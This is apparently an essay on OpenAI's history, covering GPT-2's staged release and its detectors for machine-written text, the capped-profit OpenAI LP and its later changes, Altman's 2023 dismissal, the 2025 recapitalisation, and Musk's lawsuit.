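If software could reliably pick out GPT-2's writing, publishing the model would be less dangerous. OpenAI's first detector, released in May, compared the words and word pairs in a passage. OpenAI tested it on equal numbers of human and machine passages, so guessing would have scored 50%. It was right 88% of the time for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. When GPT-2 could choose only among the 40 likeliest next words, the scores rose to 97% and 93%. (People find that kind of text harder to spot, so what fools a reader may not fool a program.)

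A stronger detector followed in November and was about 95% accurate on the full model's text. Its accuracy exceeded 90% only on passages of about 70 words or more, so it would be less reliable on the short fake comments in Zelikman's astroturfing scenario.

The 95% figure also overstates how well the detector would work on a real website, because half of the test passages were fake. Suppose that 1 in 100 posts is machine-written and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. Among 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 fakes, but it would also flag 495 of the 9,900 human posts, so about five in six flagged posts would be human. A website would do better with a detector that misses many fakes but almost never flags human writing. The Middlebury team found that GROVER, a system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, came close to this. It missed most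 of their extremist text but was almost always right about human writing, so even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from a single account would be good reason to suspect it.

GROVER's creators, who had trained it both to write and to detect fake news, argued that laboratories should publish such generators because they make the best detectors. But Solaiman and colleagues built their best detector on RoBERTa, a model that doesn't generate text, and it beat detectors of the same size built on GPT-2. It still needed samples of the largest GPT-2 model's writing, because training on a smaller model's text worked less well. OpenAI had published such samples in May, six months before it released the weights, so defenders could build at least this kind of detector without the model.

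### What nine months bought

| 2019 | Largest version available | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four versions and the first detector |
| August | 774 million | The first edition of the social-impacts report |
| November | 1.5 billion | The final edition and the stronger detector |

OpenAI released the full model in November, having seen little sign of misuse. Critics could say this proved GPT-2 had never been dangerous, and OpenAI could say the delay had prevented misuse. The evidence favors the critics, at least on the last stage of the release. Anyone could download the 774-million-parameter model from August, and readers found its stories almost as credible as the full model's, yet OpenAI found no misuse of it, so withholding the full model for another three months probably protected nobody.

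The delay led to research that might not have happened otherwise. OpenAI signed up four research partners after long negotiations, and concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone. Some other laboratories also became more careful. GROVER's creators released their model in steps, and the AI company Hugging Face held back some of its internal models. But CSET concluded that the field had not agreed on firm norms that year.

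OpenAI also took the question to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies and civil-society organisations. The two co-hosted a discussion in March 2019 and began a joint project on publication norms in June, and the Partnership published its recommendations in 2021. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, was under pressure to encourage both openness and caution. Clark (2019), in *Import AI 141*, reported in April that NeurIPS wanted reproducible research, and in 2020 the conference began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. GPT-2 may have contributed to that rule, but the idea was older. Brent Hecht, one of the people behind the RAIL licences, had co-written an essay in 2018 calling for peer review to consider harm.

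OpenAI itself did not continue with staged release, and after GPT-2 it published no weights for a new language model until 2025. On 31 January of that year, Altman said he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over releasing weights, though not all of his colleagues agreed (quoted in Willison, 2025). That August, OpenAI released two open-weight models, both called gpt-oss. Lambert, in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases*, quotes its chief operating officer as saying beforehand that the main reason was requests from developers, businesses and governments.

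Academics still make Anandkumar's argument. Artzi's July 2026 essay, *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own. But he also takes the safety case for closed models seriously, and his concern is a model that hacks into computer systems. Zhang's argument for releasing GPT-2 does not cover that danger, because scepticism can protect readers who have heard of fake text but not a company's servers. A model that can break into servers is closer to what Zhang classed as destructive, which he thought should never be easy to get.

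## OpenAI LP: the cases for and against a capped-profit company

OpenAI had been a nonprofit since its founding in 2015. On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, it set up OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company because investors could earn a return only up to a fixed limit.

### How the company worked

"LP" stands for limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the profits without running it. The original organisation, OpenAI Nonprofit, was the general partner, and the investors and employees were limited partners.

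According to OpenAI's announcement (2019), the nonprofit's board controlled the company, whose main legal duty was to advance the aims of the OpenAI Charter. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. This condition appeared in a big purple box at the start of their paperwork. OpenAI also repeated that it would merge with another organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race in which safety would suffer.

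The board's eight members were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who worked at OpenAI, and five outsiders. Only a minority of directors, at most three, could hold stakes in the company at one time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission, including any decision to pay investors or employees. The announcement did not list which directors held stakes, but it named director Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation among the investors.

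OpenAI negotiated the cap with each limited partner in advance. For the first round of investors it was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to offer lower multiples later. Investors keep their share of the profits up to the cap, and the nonprofit gets anything above it. TechCrunch gave the example of a $10 million investment, which could return at most $1 billion. If that investor's share would otherwise come to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion.

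OpenAI LP started with about 100 people, who worked on building AI systems, safety and policy. The nonprofit kept the educational programmes and some policy initiatives. From then on, OpenAI used the name "OpenAI" to mean the company.

### Why OpenAI wanted investors, and what critics disliked

OpenAI argued that the most dramatic AI systems used the most compute, and that it would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Sutskever, its chief scientist, wrote on Reddit that OpenAI could not stay at the cutting edge "without us massively increasing our compute investment". A nonprofit cannot offer its donors a share of the profits or give its employees the equity they would get at a startup. An ordinary company can do both, but its investors expect it to put their returns first. OpenAI said it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right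 balance, so it designed one.

TechCrunch accepted that it is hard for a nonprofit to outspend the world's largest companies in a field where success depends partly on budget. But it thought a cap of 10 or 20 times could have met many of the same goals, since investors could still have made huge returns. An investment has to grow by 58% a year to reach 100 times its value in ten years, or by 26% a year to do so in twenty. Very few investments ever grow that much, so a cap at that level would make no difference for most companies.

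OpenAI answered that it was not like most companies. If it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and employees, and all the excess would go to the nonprofit. TechCrunch compared this to offering great terms on land on Mars.

Critics also felt that OpenAI had broken a promise. In 2015 its founders had written that they wanted to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and that having no financial obligations would help them do it. But OpenAI LP had investors who hoped for a return. In its announcement, OpenAI did not try to reconcile the two, beyond saying that it had decided to scale up much faster than originally planned.

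A third complaint was that OpenAI could change the terms again. It had written that its commitment to the mission was permanent but that "we may update our implementation as the world changes". This seems to me the best objection. Investors can sue if a company breaks its contract with them, but they have no reason to object to a higher cap. The public, whom the nonprofit exists to benefit, would lose from a higher cap, and under American law mainly the state attorneys general can act for them.

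### Two camps, divided over AGI

In *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, Irpan described the reaction the day after the announcement. He did not share the post widely at the time because "lots of people were yelling".

According to Irpan, most defenders of the change thought AGI had a serious chance of arriving soon, which he put at roughly 5% or more. They saw taking investors' money as a necessary evil, because without it OpenAI would have no credible chance of building AGI and no say in policy decisions about it. They thought the cap and the nonprofit board would help OpenAI keep to its mission. Opponents felt betrayed. They said there were already plenty of AI startups, and now there was one fewer nonprofit laboratory. They asked what would stop OpenAI from raising the cap to 1,000 times, or stop directors with stakes from using their wealth to control the board's decisions.

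Irpan thought that explaining OpenAI's reasoning to the opponents was useless, because they already understood it but didn't think OpenAI believed it. They suspected that talk of AGI was a front for staying solvent, and the quarrel over GPT-2's publicity had made them more suspicious. Many had already concluded that OpenAI was using up researchers' goodwill to raise money for computers, and OpenAI LP looked like another example. Irpan himself thought OpenAI was probably sincere, partly because its founding aims had attracted people who expected AGI soon, but he didn't think anyone was obliged to take a company at its word.

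This explains why people disagreed about the cap. A limit of 100 times is extremely generous if OpenAI is an ordinary startup, but fairly strict if it is about to build a machine that can do most of the world's work. The worry about future changes remains, though, because someone who expects AGI soon has even more reason to care about who can change the rules.

Irpan, who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2045 (a date he later moved up to 2035), was mildly in favour of the new company. He reasoned that OpenAI would need the money if AGI came soon, and that otherwise some investors would lose money and some interesting research would get done.

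### What Clark wrote about compute

On the day of the announcement, Clark told TechCrunch by email that Sutskever and Brockman would lead on research and technology, "with Sam helping out on other aspects of management", and that the new structure was not much of a shift internally. He also said that OpenAI had been discussing the change with everyone involved for more than a year.

He did not write about OpenAI LP in the newsletter in the weeks that followed, and issues 138, 139 and 140 have no item on it. Issue 138 included a comedy routine by Naomi Saphra, a language researcher, about who pays for AI research ("I hate capitalism but I love money"). In issue 140, van der Merwe reported that when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the two companies had agreed that an ethics board would have ultimate control of any AGI that DeepMind built. The item did not mention that OpenAI had just announced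 its own way of keeping AGI out of investors' control.

Readers did encounter the premise of OpenAI's argument several times. In issue 132, Clark worried about AI research splitting into "small compute and big compute". He also covered BioBERT, a version of Google's language model BERT that Korean researchers had adapted to medical texts. Training it took more than 20 days on eight high-end graphics processors, and the researchers could not afford to use the largest version of BERT. Clark expected many more projects in which a big company trains an expensive model and others adapt it. He found it "a bit disturbing" that more and more research would depend on what private companies could spend on compute.

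In issue 136, he named four laboratories with access to huge amounts of compute: DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory and OpenAI. He wrote that most other researchers made do with computers they had built themselves or with "increasingly irrelevant" university clusters. He was covering a proposal for academics to rent cloud computing instead, which he hoped would let more people run large experiments.

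Issue 138 came out a week after OpenAI's announcement and opened with "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps at first, but simple methods with more computing power always win in the end. He cited chess, Go and speech recognition. Clark concluded that if new abilities came mainly from compute, the strategic landscape of AI would reorganise around whoever had it. A week later he thought a study of how language models keep track of grammar supported Sutton. The week after that, he offered a counterexample, a Google robot that throws objects into boxes. It combined learning with hand-written physics, though he noted that it too relied on cheap computation.

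So Clark accepted that progress depends on compute but worried about the consequences. If that is right, OpenAI did need a lot more money, but a richer OpenAI would also widen the gap between the few laboratories that could afford such research and everyone else. The newsletter didn't tell its readers what OpenAI had done, so they couldn't weigh the need for money against the wider gap.

### From no products to ChatGPT

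In March 2019, OpenAI thought it could do the most good by developing new AI technologies, "not commercial products". It hoped to work out how to make a return only once it had created safe AGI.

In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that the two companies would develop supercomputing technology together and that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. Clifford, in *Matt's Thoughts In Between*, noted that OpenAI said it was raising the money specifically to avoid having to develop a commercial product. But OpenAI also planned to license some of its technology, and Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling that technology.

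OpenAI stayed out of products for 15 months after founding OpenAI LP, then began selling access to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, in June 2020. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. However, OpenAI had described its policy on products as what it believed "today", and had never written it into the company's terms as it had the profit cap.

Irpan had imagined that OpenAI would either build AGI soon or lose its investors' money. He had not considered that it might make a great deal of money from chatbots along the way, and the capped-profit structure was not designed for that either. OpenAI had expected the hardest conflicts between profit and mission to come after it built AGI, but once it had customers and rivals, it faced them with every product release.

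### The board fires Altman

The board used its power on 17 November 2023 to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, by then OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

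Legally, the structure had worked as OpenAI described it in 2019. The nonprofit's board could fire the chief executive without asking investors, and it did. But the voting rules only guarded against directors who had money at stake, and the pressure came from people outside the board. Employees had been about to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without Altman. Many may instead have signed out of loyalty, or because the board never properly explained its decision. Whatever their reasons, the board's legal control would have been of little use if the staff had all left for another company that already had the computers.

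In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' returns, and the nonprofit would be one of its shareholders. According to *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026), the plan would have affected all the features that had set OpenAI apart: the nonprofit's undisputed control, the caps, and managers' legal duty to put safety before profits. Critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene.

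In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It kept the rest of the plan, including ending the profit cap. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, told its shareholders that nothing had really changed.

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, and Microsoft received about 27%. Employees and other investors hold the rest. According to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Files Confidentially for IPO, Following Anthropic’s Move Toward Public Markets* (2026), the foundation retains control of the company through special governance rights. These include the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Under OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, the directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders'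 returns, on questions of safety and security, whereas in 2019 the Charter came first on every question.

The nonprofit's control has therefore lasted, though in a weaker form. OpenAI had planned to end it, and probably would have done so without the attorneys general's involvement.

### What happened to the cap

For a few years, OpenAI offered new investors lower caps, as it had said it would. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". But in 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025. The post found no sign that OpenAI had ever acknowledged this.

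With a 20% annual rise, the cap doubles about every four years, and a cap of 10 times becomes 62 times after ten years. An investor whose stake grew by less than 20% a year would never reach the cap.

The 2025 recapitalisation then abolished the cap, and investors now hold ordinary shares. Altman told staff in May of that year that the capped-profit structure had made sense when it looked as though one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. OpenAI's lawyers also told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to put money in because of the unusual structure. That partly fits OpenAI's original reasoning, since it had created the company to raise money.

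The cap may also have been about to restrict the first investors' returns, although critics had said in 2019 that it was too high to be much of a limit. OpenAI did not say in its announcement at what valuation those investors had bought in. If it was $3 billion, a stake would have been worth 100 times as much when investors valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025, before allowing for the new shares issued in between.

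Whether the nonprofit gained or lost depends on how well OpenAI does. Suppose the company eventually pays out a total of V, and that the caps of all its investors and employees add up to C. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would get V − C, or nothing if V was smaller than C. Under the new ones, it gets about 0.26V. The two are equal when V is about 1.35 times C. OpenAI has not published the sum of the caps, but if it were $1 trillion, a company that paid out $1 trillion would now give the foundation $260 billion instead of nothing. A company that paid out $10 trillion would give it $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. (The foundation also has a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap.)

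So the foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI becomes only a very successful company, but much worse if OpenAI creates the enormous wealth it predicted in 2019, which is the outcome the cap was meant for.

### Musk's lawsuit and the stock market

A jury heard the argument about the founding promise in 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years and left its board in February 2018, accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a money-making business without his knowledge. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

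On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing and never reached the accusations themselves (The Decoder, 2026), so the verdict leaves open whether OpenAI broke its promise. Clark's remark to TechCrunch implies that the discussions had started by early March 2018, around the time Musk left, but Clark did not say whether "everyone involved" included Musk.

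Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. It had not decided when to go ahead, and Fox Business' *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* quotes it as saying "it may be a while", because some of its plans would be easier as a private company. In 2019, every investor had to sign a document that put the Charter ahead of their money. People who buy shares on a stock exchange sign no such document, so after a listing the foundation and the directors it appoints would be responsible for holding the company to its mission when shareholders want something else.
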